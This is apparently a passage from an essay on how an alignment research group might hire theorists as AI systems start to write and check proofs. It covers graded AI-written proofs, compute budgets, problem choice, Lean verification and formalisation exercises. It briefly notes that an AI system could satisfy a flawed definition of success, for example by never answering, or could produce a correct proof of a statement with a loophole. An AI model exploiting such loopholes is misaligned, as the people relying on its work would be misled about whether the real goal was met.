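Employers could instead allow AI and grade the candidate's judgement, for example by giving everyone the same AI-written proof and asking where it is most likely to be wrong. First Proof offers plenty of examples of such proofs, since it publishes AI systems' answers together with the referees' reports. One answer that the referees rejected in June relied on a false lemma, supposedly a consequence of published work. The cited sources don't seem to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample. Anyone who checked where the lemma came from would have found the weak point. ARC would need to write its own examples in simpler mathematics, because the published ones require specialist knowledge and AI systems may already have read the reports.

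AI systems can look for errors too, so an employer should try any such task on current systems before using it. The results soon go out of date. In late April, First Proof tried its June problems on several leading models, which solved none. About a month later, stronger systems solved seven.

Allowing AI also won't necessarily spread out the scores. The MATS exercise was meant to measure judgement, but applicants flagged for misusing AI scored about as well as the best of the others. If every applicant had used AI that way, the exercise might have been much less useful for distinguishing between them.

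A candidate's budget also matters when AI is allowed. ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and solved two more problems. First Proof warns that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics, and it could also keep candidates from getting a job. An employer can avoid this by giving every candidate the same system and budget.

Who wrote which line matters less in a trial of several weeks. Visitors can use the same tools as their colleagues, and a supervisor can judge what they add by seeing which lemma they ask for, whether they notice a bad answer, and what they try next. The final talk becomes weaker evidence, though, because the visitor may have contributed little to a neat theorem, so supervisors would need to rely more on weekly conversations. Trials also cost far too much to replace a test that hundreds of people might take.

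### Whether theorists still need to write proofs

The Alignment Research Center is tentatively inviting expressions of interest from "automation engineers", who would use AI to automate its research, but it has no concrete timeline for hiring any. If these engineers succeed, writing proofs without AI may become a small part of a theorist's job, and a test of it would no longer be a work sample in the strict sense.

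Proving is only one part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues consider it at least as important to find new conjectures and the right definitions and frameworks, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do this. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) goes somewhat further by comparing how well AI systems choose productive directions, but it uses 82 problems that people had already posed.

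In June, First Proof's Nikhil Srivastava said that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving problems. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that a colleague of Srivastava's used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one of them was really good. This makes the ability to pick the good one valuable. If a researcher recognised a good question 90 percent of the time and wrongly approved 10 percent of bad ones, they would approve about 11 questions from a set of 100 with one good one, and only one in 12 of their approvals would be good. If they wrongly approved only 2 percent of bad questions, almost one in three of their approvals would be good. This difference matters a great deal when each choice leads to months of work.

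This supports testing problem choice, and some mathematicians want their whole field to move in a similar direction. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should value "proof generation" less and "proof digestion" more, meaning work such as explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof of a result.

Digestion still requires a good understanding of proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, described one of the main findings in June as "how hard it is to check these solutions". Checking 39 answers took 30 experts two days. Computers can do part of this work. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. But Lean can confirm only that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to check that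 this statement is the one people care about.

Mathematicians have an agreed statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to check work against, but alignment theorists often have no agreed statement of their problem. An AI system could have produced a correct, machine-checked proof of the first version of ARC's central conjecture, and the proof would have been worthless because the statement had a loophole. To notice the loophole, a researcher has to think about what would count as a proof, and a good proof test measures a similar skill.

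Understanding a proof also shows where its result applies. Cifuentes, for example, showed that the theorem about agents and world models didn't need two of its original assumptions. A researcher who knew only that a computer had accepted the original theorem wouldn't know which assumptions were essential, and would struggle to judge what the theorem implies about a real AI system. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument nobody can understand is not a proof. That seems too strong for ARC's purposes. If a machine-checked proof showed that a method for estimating catastrophic behaviour always works, ARC could use the method before anyone understood why it works.

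A supervised proof test could also remain useful even if theorists stopped writing proofs, because a test can predict job performance without resembling the job. Alpöge's case gives this some support. He chose to adapt a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and Claude worked out crucial details. Someone with little mathematical training probably wouldn't have made that choice. But one exceptional mathematician's case can't show how much unaided skill an ordinary theorist needs to direct an AI system well.

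Tests of formalisation need some care because the word covers two tasks. One is translating a finished proof into Lean. AI systems can increasingly do this, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* noted in November 2026, so it would be a poor choice for a new test. The other is turning a vague idea into an exact statement worth proving. To test this, an employer could give candidates an informal aim, such as getting an AI system to report a burglary that the camera missed, and three proposed definitions of success. A system that never answers might satisfy one definition, and another might be impossible to meet. Candidates would have 40 minutes under supervision to find the flaws and write a better definition. This is harder to mark than a puzzle, and AI may soon be good at it too, but it tests a skill theorists will need as long as people decide what to prove.

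The weight to give each skill depends on whether AI replaces a researcher's own mathematical ability or multiplies it. If AI raised everyone's mathematics to 9 out of 10, fit by Abram Demski's rule would depend on philosophy alone, and a mathematics test would be pointless. If people can use AI only as far as they can check its work, better mathematicians will gain more from it, and the test will matter more. Checking was difficult in June, which for now favours the view that AI multiplies ability. Better automatic checking would make replacement more likely wherever the statement itself is not in doubt.
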